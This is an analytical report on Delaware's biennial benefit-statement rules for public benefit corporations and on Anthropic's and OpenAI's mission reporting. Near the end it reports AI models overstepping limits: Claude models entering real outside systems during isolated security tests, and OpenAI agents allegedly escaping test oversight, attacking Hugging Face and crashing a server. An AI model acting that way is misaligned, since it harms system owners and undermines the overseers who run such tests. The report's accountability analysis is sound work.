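# Biennial public benefit reports by AI companies organised as public benefit corporations

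## What Delaware law requires and who can enforce it

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that its directors must balance against stockholders' financial interests. The charter, formally called the certificate of incorporation, is the founding document a company files with the state. Anthropic, PBC, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI Group PBC, which makes ChatGPT, are both Delaware PBCs. Delaware law requires every PBC to give its stockholders a benefit statement at least once every two years, explaining how it has promoted the benefit in its charter and the interests of the people its conduct affects. This statement is the only account of the mission that Delaware's PBC rules require a company to write.

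### The charter and the balancing duty

Delaware's legislature created the public benefit corporation in 2013. B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies companies for their social and environmental conduct, had brought a model statute to the bar committee that recommends changes to Delaware's corporate law. Frederick Alexander, who chaired the committee at the time, recalls in *The Public Benefit Corporation Guidebook* (2016) that its members disliked the idea at first. They thought regulation was the proper way to address corporate harm, and they worried that managers would abuse the new discretion in takeover fights. The governor and the secretary of state encouraged the committee to reconsider, and Delaware adopted its own statute, which is more flexible on reporting than B Lab's model.

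Sections 361 to 368 of Delaware's General Corporation Law govern public benefit corporations (PBCs). Under section 362, the charter must state in its heading that the company is a PBC and must name one or more specific public benefits. The law defines a public benefit broadly, as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, entities, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders, including artistic, medical, religious, scientific and technological effects. Alexander advises companies to be specific enough to satisfy the statute but loose enough to avoid amending the charter later. For example, a company that feeds schoolchildren should name nutritious meals as its benefit and leave out how it currently provides them. This advice is sound for the company, but it means that stockholders can rarely learn from the charter alone what would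 count as progress.

Under the balancing duty in section 365(a), directors must manage the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in the charter. The section assigns no weights to these interests. Alexander thinks the word "balance" probably means that each must get at least some weight, but doubts that this matters much in practice, because of the protection in section 365(b).

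Under section 365(b), a director satisfies the balancing duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." This is close to the ordinary business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess a board's honest decisions. Under the same section, directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to serve. Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. If a director has no conflict, a failure to balance is not bad faith or disloyalty for the purpose of director liability, unless the charter provides otherwise.

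No Delaware court had ruled on the duties of PBC directors until Drakes Landing on July 29, 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026). The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students and was short of cash in early 2025. Two lenders that held about a quarter of its stock offered financing that could raise their share to nearly 85%. A special committee of independent directors approved it, and other stockholders sued, arguing that the committee had not searched properly for a better deal.

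When directors of an ordinary company sell control of it, they must seek the best price for stockholders, a rule known as Revlon after the 1986 case that established it. The court held that this rule does not fit a PBC, whose directors have three interests to balance, and it dismissed the suit under section 365(b). The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was disinterested and had complained only about money. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) points out that their complaint used the words "public benefit" only once, to describe the type of company. The court reasoned that a plaintiff must plead facts about all three interests to show that PBC directors were uninformed. Morrison Foerster thinks this suggests that a director could defend a decision by showing that they considered any one of the three, but it advises boards to consider and document them all.

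Directors had some of this protection before the PBC existed. Joo (2025) argues in *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?* that benefit corporation statutes are redundant, because the business judgment rule already lets directors of any company pursue social goals as long as they do not announce that they are ignoring stockholders. Drakes Landing is some evidence against that view, since both sides agreed that the stricter Revlon review would have applied to an ordinary company. But the more lenient review protected the directors and did nothing for MPower's mission. It may not have decided the outcome either, because Greco and Guarnera (2026) report in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that the judge would "almost certainly" have dismissed the claim under a separate safe harbor open to all Delaware companies.

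The hard part of a balancing suit for a stockholder is getting facts about what the board did for the public benefit and for the people affected by the company. The company must provide some of these facts in its benefit statement.

### What the benefit statement must contain

Section 366(b) requires four things:

1. the objectives that the board has established;
2. the standards that the board has adopted to measure progress;
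3. objective factual information, based on those standards, about the company's success in meeting the objectives;
4. an assessment of that success.

All four required elements apply to both the benefit in the charter and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Companies can easily overlook those interests when drafting because they like to write about their mission.

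In an example with invented numbers, the board of Alexander's school-meals company sets an objective of ten million meals in two years, and adopts as its standard the number of meals that meet a published nutrition guideline. The factual information is the count, say seven million, and the assessment must address the shortfall of three million. The company also affects its kitchen staff and suppliers, so the board needs objectives for them too, perhaps on injuries and late payments, with standards and figures for each.

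The four items depend on one another. Facts count toward the third item only if they are based on a standard the board adopted, and a standard is of little use without an objective to measure against. A list of donations, research papers and satisfied customers that isn't tied to an objective does not meet the section's requirements. But the board picks both the objectives and the standards, and the section sets no minimum for either and no deadline for choosing them. As the section is worded, a board could choose its objectives late in the two years, when it already knows the results.

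Cooley GO, a guidance site run by the law firm Cooley, advises companies to choose objectives and standards when they become PBCs and to track them from then on. In its example, a PBC formed on March 1, 2025 must deliver its first statement by March 1, 2027. Companies can choose the format, and Cooley's lawyers have seen formal notices, letters from chief executives and slide decks. No outside party has to check the contents. But the site warns that misleading claims can create legal liability even when only stockholders receive them, and it advises companies to report setbacks as well as successes.

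Section 366(c) allows but does not require a company to commit itself, in its charter or bylaws, to reporting more often than every two years, making the statement available to the public, and using a third-party standard (a measure of public benefit written by someone other than the company) or obtaining periodic certification from an outside body. The law requires companies to provide the statement to stockholders alone. Anthropic's stockholders include the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees that holds a special class of stock. Section 366 does not require a company to file the statement with a regulator, and it sets no penalty for a statement that is late, inaccurate or missing.

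### How the model legislation differs

B Lab's model legislation, which many other states have adopted in some form, makes compulsory most of what Delaware leaves optional. The report is annual and public, and it must use a third-party standard. The District of Columbia's version, in the D.C. Code under *Annual benefit report*, is a good example of how much further such a law can go. A benefit corporation there must:

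- describe how it pursued its public benefit, how much it created, and anything that hindered it;
- assess its overall social and environmental performance against a third-party standard, and explain why it chose that standard;
- disclose any connection with the organisation behind the standard that might affect its credibility;
- send the report to shareholders each year and post it on the company's website, if it has one;
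- deliver a copy to the Mayor for filing with the company's regular biennial report.

The company may leave directors' pay and financial or proprietary information out of the posted and filed copies, which could remove a good deal of an AI developer's report.

Delaware's law is more demanding than the District's in one respect. The District requires a narrative of what the company did, while Delaware requires facts measured against objectives that the board set, which makes a missed target harder to leave out. The stronger publication rules also do nothing more to check that reports are accurate. Joo notes that the model legislation expressly says the report need not be audited and specifies no consequence for failing to file one or for filing an inaccurate one.

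Joo is also sceptical of third-party standards. B Lab's certification requires 80 points out of 200, with no minimum in any category, so a company can make up for poor wages with good scores elsewhere. The coffee company Nespresso won certification in 2022 with its lowest hourly wage redacted from the public version of its answers. A third-party standard stops a company from judging itself entirely by its own criteria, but someone still has to check whether the standard measures the right things.

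### Who can sue over the balancing duty

Under Section 367, plaintiffs can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company's shares trade on a national securities exchange, the threshold is 2% or stock worth $2 million, whichever is less, so it is $2 million for any listed company worth more than $100 million.

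Listing greatly reduces the required stake in a very large company. Suppose a PBC is worth $1 trillion, close to the value that Straight Arrow News gave for Anthropic in *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. While the company is private, the required 2% of its shares is worth $20 billion. Few holders have that much, though the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI Group PBC's stock, is well above 2%. Once the company lists, $2 million of stock is enough. That is 0.0002% of the company, one ten-thousandth of the stake required before, and a small fund or a few long-serving employees could meet it.

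A plaintiff cannot avoid the stockholding threshold by relabelling the claim. The earlier text, in the Delaware Code's section on *Derivative suits* (2019), allowed holders with enough stock to bring a derivative suit, meaning one on the company's behalf. The present text bars anyone below the threshold from bringing any action over the balancing duty, whether individual, derivative or of another type, as Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo (2020) explain in *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*. By contrast, the D.C. Code's section on the *Right of action* and section 14623 of the California Corporations Code let any shareholder or director sue derivatively, with no minimum holding.

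A plaintiff who meets the threshold must still overcome section 365(b). Alexander expects that the plaintiff would have to show that directors had stopped pursuing one of the three interests, pursued it so weakly that it amounted to conscious disregard, or made a trade-off that no rational person would make. Unless a director had a conflict of interest, the remedy would be an injunction, not damages.

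### What a stockholder can do about a missing statement

Section 367 refers only to section 365(a). The duty to provide a benefit statement is in section 366(b), so on the plain wording a holder of one share could sue over a missing statement without meeting any ownership threshold. But nothing in the PBC subchapter expressly creates such a suit. Morrison Foerster calls the biennial report a legal obligation but doesn't describe how a stockholder would enforce it. Cooley GO discusses liability for misleading statements but names no remedy for a missing one. The court decided Drakes Landing under section 365 and left the question open.

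A comparison with other statutes helps the stockholder somewhat. The model legislation, reproduced in Prince's *B Lab Statutory Model*, allows claims over violations of its chapter only in a special proceeding, which outside shareholders can start only if they hold at least 2% of a class of stock. Delaware has no such general bar, and Section 361 keeps PBCs subject to the rest of the state's corporate law. A stockholder could therefore plausibly ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order the company to send stockholders the statement that the statute requires. The company's best reply is that legislators write this remedy explicitly when they want it. The Montana Legislature's *HB 258*, a 2015 bill, expressly listed failure to deliver or post the annual report as a ground for suit. The stockholder probably has the better argument, but winning would only produce an order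 to send a statement that the board would write.

Stockholders can also seek to inspect a company's books and records under section 220 of the Delaware Code, however few shares they own. The stockholder must make a written demand under oath, in good faith and for a proper purpose, and describe that purpose and the records with reasonable particularity. If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, the stockholder can go to the Court of Chancery. Curiosity and disagreement with a board decision are not proper purposes, according to Goodwin (2025), another law firm. Investigating wrongdoing is a proper purpose if the stockholder can show a credible basis for suspecting it. A benefit statement more than two years overdue seems a fair basis, though no court has said so.

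Until 2025 the section did not define "books and records", and courts sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails and text messages. The amended version, which applies to demands made after February 17, 2025, defines the term with a closed list of documents.

The records a stockholder can demand to inspect include every written or electronic communication to stockholders generally in the three years before the demand. A benefit statement that the company has sent out is one such communication. Since the gap between statements cannot lawfully exceed two years, an established PBC that obeys the law will always have at least one from that period. If the company never wrote a statement, there is none to inspect. The court may order a "functional equivalent" when certain records, such as minutes or annual financial statements, do not exist, but stockholder communications are not among those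 records.

The other entry covers board minutes and the materials that directors received for their decisions. These may be more useful than the statement itself, because they should show whether and when the board established the objectives and adopted the standards that Section 366(b) presupposes, and what information it had at the time. To obtain records not on the list, such as internal emails about the mission, the stockholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary.

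The company can redact material unrelated to the stockholder's stated purpose and impose reasonable limits on confidentiality, use and distribution, so a successful demand does not necessarily make a benefit statement public. Directors have a broader right of inspection, which extends to other corporate records for any purpose reasonably related to their position. A company that resists must prove that the director's purpose is improper.

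## How Anthropic's 2026 report meets the four requirements

Anyone can read Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, and the company promises to publish one every year, both of which go further than Delaware law requires. The report is weaker on the four things that section 366(b) requires it to contain. Its objectives describe the state of the whole world, with no dates or quantities, and most of the figures near the front are examples of useful work done with Claude. This assessment is based on the report's contents page, the opening of its foreword and the company's web summary of its goals, so the chapters may fill some of the gaps.

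### The charter and the earlier statements

Anthropic's first charter, from 2021, committed the company to developing advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The software developer Willison (2026) found this wording in charter documents that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the State of Delaware, and notes that no later version up to 2024 uses it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock offering, gives the current purpose as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

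The new wording suits a company that worries about catastrophe, since preventing a disaster is not obviously a cultural, social or technological improvement. But it is harder to report on, because it drops those three categories, which a board could have covered one by one, and places the benefit well beyond any two-year reporting period. The report therefore has to rely more on the objectives the board sets itself.

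If the two-year clock started in 2021, Anthropic owed its stockholders benefit statements in 2023 and 2025. No public copy of either has turned up, and the company mentions neither on its web page about the 2026 report. It may have sent them to stockholders privately, as the law allows. Under section 220, a stockholder could demand to inspect the 2025 statement.

### The report and its legal status

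The cover of the 2026 report gives the year but no month or day. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chairperson of its board, wrote the foreword. A short introduction follows, then a chapter of two or three pages on each of five "pillars", a two-page commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust and an appendix. On its web page, also titled *Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic gives each pillar a one-line goal:

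1. "The technical problems of AI safety are solved": developers can build and release powerful AI without severe, irreversible harms.
2. "AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law": developers everywhere follow safe practices, which industry norms sustain and regulators enforce.
3. "AI strengthens democracy and global stability": democracies lead in AI and use it to serve the public and promote peace.
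4. "AI expands prosperity and human flourishing": AI brings unprecedented growth, which lets every person pursue a good life.
5. "AI's benefits are shared by everyone": the benefits reach people everywhere, and so do the opportunities.

Anthropic neither mentions section 366 nor calls the report its benefit statement on the web page or in the opening of the foreword. Amodei writes that the company owes "the public an honest accounting", whereas the statute requires a statement to stockholders. One document can serve both audiences if it has the required contents and the company provides it to stockholders. If this report is the benefit statement, stockholders can hold it to the four requirements; if not, Anthropic must give them another document, due in 2027 if the last one went out in 2025.

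It is also unclear whether Anthropic's promise to report annually is legally binding. On the cover pages of the S-1, Anthropic explains its balancing duty, its charter purpose and its unusual share classes, but does not mention any commitment to report. Readers can check for one in the charter and bylaws, which companies file as exhibits to an S-1. If neither contains the commitment, annual publication is voluntary, and a later board could go back to a private statement every two years.

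### Objectives and standards

The five goals are the closest match to the objectives that the statute requires. They describe the world Anthropic wants rather than what the company itself will do. This fits a charter that refers to all humanity, and it prevents the company from claiming success merely by finishing its own projects. Amodei also acknowledges that Anthropic controls some of the outcomes directly and can achieve others only by working with governments and other organisations.

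However, Anthropic can neither meet nor clearly miss goals like these within two years. Safety laws may spread with little help from the company, and if they don't spread, it can reasonably blame legislators. Two of the pillars are also closely tied to its commercial interests. American leadership in AI counts toward Pillar 3 and growth from AI counts toward Pillar 4, and both tend to come with higher sales of Claude.

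The statute also requires objectives for the people the company's conduct materially affects. None of the five goals names such a group. "Everyone" includes workers who lose their jobs to AI, people who live near data centres and Anthropic's own staff, but a goal for everyone doesn't commit the board to anything for any of them. The board must also have established the objectives. A foreword by its chairperson suggests that the directors knew of the pillars, but only a board resolution would show that they adopted them.

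On standards, Amodei writes that the report sets out how Anthropic defines success. The one-line goals contain no measures, and the web summary does not name a third-party standard. Delaware doesn't require one, and there is a decent case for doing without, because readers would learn little about whether an AI model is safe from a general scorecard for corporate conduct. But when a company publishes its definition of success together with its results, readers can't tell which came first. Annual publication would help, because if Anthropic keeps the same measures in 2027, readers will know that it fixed them before it had that year's results.

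One risk is that a company can choose measures that favour it. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that experts think Anthropic's governance arrangements give it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

### Facts and assessment

The foreword includes figures on how Claude has been used. The World Health Organization's Africa office used to take up to a day to produce its situation report on an Ebola outbreak, and now takes less than an hour with Claude. Security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. In Burkina Faso, a team working with the International Rescue Committee used Claude to turn clinic registers into dashboards, which showed a surge of 25,000 pneumonia cases. The dashboards also showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with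 a health worker present.

These facts are specific and mostly checkable. But section 366(b) requires facts based on the board's standards, and few of these would measure progress toward any of the five goals. The Ebola example comes closest, because it compares the same task before and after. The number of software flaws found doesn't show how many have been fixed. The Burkina Faso figures describe a problem in the clinics, which the team is still investigating. A later report could measure the benefit by giving the share of attended births before and after the team acted on those figures.

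Amodei also cites a survey in which 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries described what they want from AI. The sample is large, but everyone in it already uses Claude, and what they want from AI doesn't show what they have received from it.

The fourth requirement is an assessment of success. Anthropic groups the pillar chapters under the heading "Our assessment", and Amodei's overall verdict is "significant progress". Without targets, readers can't tell how much progress would have been too little. The trustees' commentary is a good addition because the trustees have no financial stake in a flattering verdict. But the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, and nothing on the contents page indicates that anyone audited the figures, so the commentary doesn't amount to assurance.

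A better assessment would also cover what the mission cost. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic could draw on a list that chief executive Dario Amodei gave in October of commercially costly choices made for safety, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). The choices include strict safeguards against biological weapons, a delay to the Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. If the report included this list with an estimate of the revenue lost to each choice, stockholders would learn more about how the board balances its three interests than they would from success stories.

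### Pillar 1: safety

The title of Pillar 1, "The technical problems of AI safety are solved", is a goal but is easy to misread as a finding. Mowshowitz used the opposite statement as a heading in the same post. The goal loosely implies a standard, the absence of severe and irreversible harms, but it is a poor one. A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the problems are solved, and smaller failures would not count against the goal, even though they might be the best warning of a large one.

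Anthropic sets much better safety objectives elsewhere, such as one in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. On February 19, 2026, the company promised to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards), with a target date of January 1, 2027. The method had to match or beat the combined findings of everyone in the company's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic said in advance that it would write a report comparing the two sets of findings, and that it was only moderately confident of succeeding.

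Anthropic announced in October that it had met the goal early, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April 20 to September 11. Anthropic graded its own work. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, while the bounties in the comparison tested safeguards against biological weapons, so a careful reader would check whether the comparison supports the whole goal. Readers can check the claim because the goal has an objective, a standard, a factual result and an assessment, in the order the statute implies.

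Anthropic also admits weaknesses more readily in its technical documents. The *Risk Report* (August 2026) has about sixty pages on the danger that its models might act against their developers' intentions, compared with three pages for the whole of Pillar 1. It rates several of the risks as low or very unlikely, but it also lists limitations, including that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. A benefit statement doesn't need that much detail, but it could give each main conclusion in a line, with the reason it might be wrong.

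### Pillar 5: shared benefits

Progress on Pillar 5 is also hard to measure. Its goal does not specify which benefits should reach people, how many people they should reach, or by when. The examples from Burkina Faso and the Democratic Republic of the Congo show that Claude is useful in poor countries, but not how its benefits are divided between rich and poor.

A board could easily turn one commitment into a measurable objective. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 18 that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company's initial public offering on November 19 valued it at $1.5 trillion. At that value, 5% would be worth about $75 billion. If $1.5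 trillion were also the baseline, growth to $2.25 trillion would let the board raise the share to 7%, or about $158 billion.

This is a very large sum, but so far it is an input. The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so it can make donations or pay groups of people directly, and Anthropic decides when to spend and on whom. Anthropic should report each year how much the fund paid out, who received it and what changed for them. Readers could then see a shortfall, for example if the shares gained value but the fund spent little.

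In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledges that most of its work for the mission happens inside the business, and that activities such as safety research and discounts for nonprofits also have commercial value. That is reasonable, but since discounts can also win customers, a report that counts them as public benefit should include their cost.

### The pause commitments and the break-ins

Two events of 2026 are a good test of whether the report covers bad news. In February, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable models, and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Later in the year, it disclosed that Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Neither event has its own chapter in the report, and Anthropic mentions neither on the report's web page. Any discussion of them would be in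 the chapter on Pillar 1, or in the 2027 edition for the break-ins if Anthropic published the report before disclosing them.

Critics treat the February change as a broken promise. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, including that the company gave up its commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give adequate assurance about risk. Dario Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. The wider defence was that Anthropic's strategy is a "race to the top", showing other developers how to build AI responsibly, and that this works far better from the frontier. The argument is coherent, and stockholders could weigh it if a benefit statement gave the old commitment, the new one and the board's reasons for the change.

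The break-ins are harder to defend. *AI safety warnings put the pace of development under scrutiny* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes them as unauthorised activity in exercises that Anthropic had meant to isolate from the outside world. Calvin objected to a letter in which the company told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

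The company's technical review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), is more candid than the letter. It covers four incidents and attributes the internet connection to a misconfiguration. It still judges the models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. In October the company published a further review of unintended actions by its models, listed on its *Alignment* page.

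Anthropic has disclosed both matters publicly, but leaving them out of its public benefit report might well be lawful, because a board that never adopted a standard on pausing or on unauthorised access has nothing to report under it. The better argument for including the break-ins is that the report must cover the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the owners of the systems are among them. The board could set an objective that no Claude model will enter an outside system without permission, use the number of such incidents as its standard, and report at least four for 2026.

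The most prominent criticism came on November 18, the day before the IPO. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning of the dangers, and of using its safety reputation to win over investors, employees and the public. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and some people who run AI companies. Hiscott and Hendrycks counted more than 1,000 signatories by November 24.

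The statement is only three sentences long and offers no evidence itself. The organisers' charges, as Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets them out, are more specific, and a benefit report could answer each with facts:

- **Self-improving AI.** The organisers say that Anthropic warns about it while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz likewise reads the filing as making it the core business plan.
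- **Weaker pledges.** This refers to the February change. The statement says that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly", which is debatable, since the August risk report has a section on changes to the policy. Amodei defended the change and did not deny it.
- **Lobbying.** The organisers say that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Amodei says that it argued for a stronger version of SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, than the one that passed. Under Pillar 2, the company could list every bill it lobbied on and the changes it asked for.

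An investor might not find these answers in the prospectus. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticises the filing for including little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. A thorough benefit report could partly serve that purpose.

### Who can act on the report

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the most direct power. Its Class T stock generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, so trustees who found the report evasive could replace those directors without going to court. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors. But they also contribute to the report, so they are less detached readers of it.

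A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, calls the trust and the board weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. The S-1 suggests that the founders have more influence than the investors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors not chosen by the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will take charge only once enough founders have left.

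Ordinary stockholders share the remaining 49.9% of the general vote, so even together they could not outvote the founders on a proposal for outside assurance or a third-party standard. Anthropic warns in the filing that its structure may make it hard for voting shareholders to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Public pressure from a large investor did not stop the offering either. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, whose office oversees the city's pension investments, urged the company to pause it until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*.

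The listing made it easier for stockholders to sue over the balancing duty, since holding $2 million of stock is now enough. A holder with far less can use section 220 to ask for the minutes and board papers, which should show whether the directors adopted the five pillars as their objectives.

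## What OpenAI owes and what it has reported

OpenAI must report more often and more publicly than Delaware law requires, but its first report appears to be late. The deal that allowed its 2025 restructuring obliges it to publish a report on its mission at least once a year. The first was due in late October 2026, on the most natural reading of the deal, and none had appeared by early December. The benefit statement that OpenAI owes its stockholders under Delaware law is not due until October 2027.

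### The charter and the first benefit statement

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later ran its business through a for-profit subsidiary, which it turned into OpenAI Group PBC in 2025. Delaware approved the new company's 30-page charter on October 28, as Donovan notes in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. Under the two-year rule, its first benefit statement is due by October 28, 2027. No early statement or public promise of one has turned up.

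The public benefit in the charter is the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. Like Anthropic's purpose, this is too broad to measure without narrower objectives. It also concerns who benefits from AGI, not who builds it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates that campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, points out that the company sometimes describes its mission as building AGI. A benefit statement that counted new models as progress would also mistake building AGI for the mission.

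OpenAI's benefit statement should cover safety, although Fortune (2026) reports that the company removed all references to safety from the mission statement in its 2025 tax form. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the deal, treats that change as removing safety from the mission, but the deal ties the PBC to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain found no public change to that mission since the restructuring. Delaware's attorney general understands it to include the safe development and distribution of AGI, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

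Section 366(c) allows a company's charter or bylaws to require it to publish the statement, but OpenAI's probably do not. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites specific articles of the charter for several other terms, but attributes the duty to report publicly only to the attorneys general. The charter is public, so readers can check it.

OpenAI could also promise to report as part of a stock offering. It announced in June 2026 that it had submitted an S-1, as Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, but the filing is confidential. Chief executive Sam Altman said in September that the company would not rush to go public, according to Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*. The latest timetable puts the offering in the first half of 2027, according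 to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). If OpenAI keeps to that timetable, investors will buy shares on the stock market months before the first benefit statement is due, which makes the annual report more important to them.

### The annual public report

Delaware does not require PBCs to report to the public each year, but OpenAI agreed to do so in its restructuring agreements. These are a memorandum with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a statement of no objection from Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, both from October 2025. The agreements contain 20 concessions that OpenAI made so that the two officials would not oppose the restructuring.

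In the memorandum published by the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agrees that the PBC will provide "fully public reports at least annually" demonstrating progress toward its mission. Not For Private Gain cites a matching paragraph in Delaware's statement, though Delaware's press release does not include it.

| | Benefit statement | Annual public report |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | Section 366(b) | Restructuring agreements |
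| Recipients | Stockholders | The public |
| Frequency | At least every two years | At least every year |
| First due | October 28, 2027 | Late October 2026, on the natural reading |
| Contents | Objectives, standards, facts and an assessment | Progress toward the mission |
| Who could enforce it | Stockholders, though no court has tested this | The attorneys general |

The memorandum sets no date for the first report, but it requires OpenAI to report at least annually, and a company that publishes nothing in the twelve months after its restructuring has not done that. OpenAI could make the weak argument that the date was left out deliberately, because a term on the nonprofit's board does have a deadline of one year after the restructuring, and that a report on 2026 could therefore come out in early 2027.

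The required contents of the annual reports are vague, and OpenAI could arguably meet the requirement with a list of achievements. Such a list would not be enough for a benefit statement, so OpenAI would do better to build the annual reports around the four statutory items from the start. The 2027 report could then also serve as the benefit statement if the company sent it to stockholders.

### What the attorneys general receive and what they can do

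The attorneys general have power over OpenAI because a nonprofit controls it. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state. Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in this case are all of humanity. Under the memorandum, California also receives information that the public does not:

- Senior PBC managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations and its progress toward the mission.
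- The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a weakening of its own special stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
- The nonprofit must give advance notice of material changes to the authority of its Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI must hand over the contract that gives this committee an approval right over the PBC's safety decisions.

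The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense only to review transactions that require 21 days' notice, not to audit the annual report.

If OpenAI fails to publish, California can take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The nonprofit is the contracting party in the memorandum and has the power to make the PBC publish, so a court would most naturally order it to do so. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent, so its duty to report each year is more secure than Anthropic's promise, unless Anthropic has written that promise into its charter or bylaws. A missing report would be a fairly clear breach, but a thin one would be harder to challenge, because the memorandum sets no standard for how much progress OpenAI must demonstrate or how it must do so.

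In November 2026, California sued OpenAI's nonprofit and its PBC over an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and nuisance, which don't depend on the restructuring agreements. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight in its tests while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. Broad assurances about safety in a public benefit report could become evidence in a similar case.

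### How an outsider could check safety decisions

The most important concession in OpenAI's charter exempts safety and security issues from the balancing duty. On these issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain had warned in a May 2025 letter that the directors would otherwise have no primary duty to the mission.

The rule also covers the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

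An outsider can't check this rule from results alone. If OpenAI releases a model on schedule, directors who thought only of humanity might have made the same choice as directors who thought mainly of revenue. A benefit statement would have to show how they decided. For each major safety decision, it would need to give:

- the date, the question and the body that decided it;
- the evidence of risk that the directors had, including any outside advice;
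- the alternatives they considered, such as a delay, and why their choice served the mission best;
- whether their papers discussed revenue, fundraising or competitors' launches;
- any safeguards they required, and whether the company put them in place.

The statement would also need to define "safety and security". OpenAI has not published its interpretation, according to Not For Private Gain. Without one, a board could treat a launch date as a commercial matter and balance it against profit in the usual way.

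The public also does not know whether the committee had any role in OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face attack. According to the coalition, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation on June 27, 2026, but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company patched the server and resumed the evaluations on July 7. Employees made these decisions, but the rule in the charter binds directors. A useful statement would therefore give the date when directors first heard of the problem and the decisions that were brought to them.

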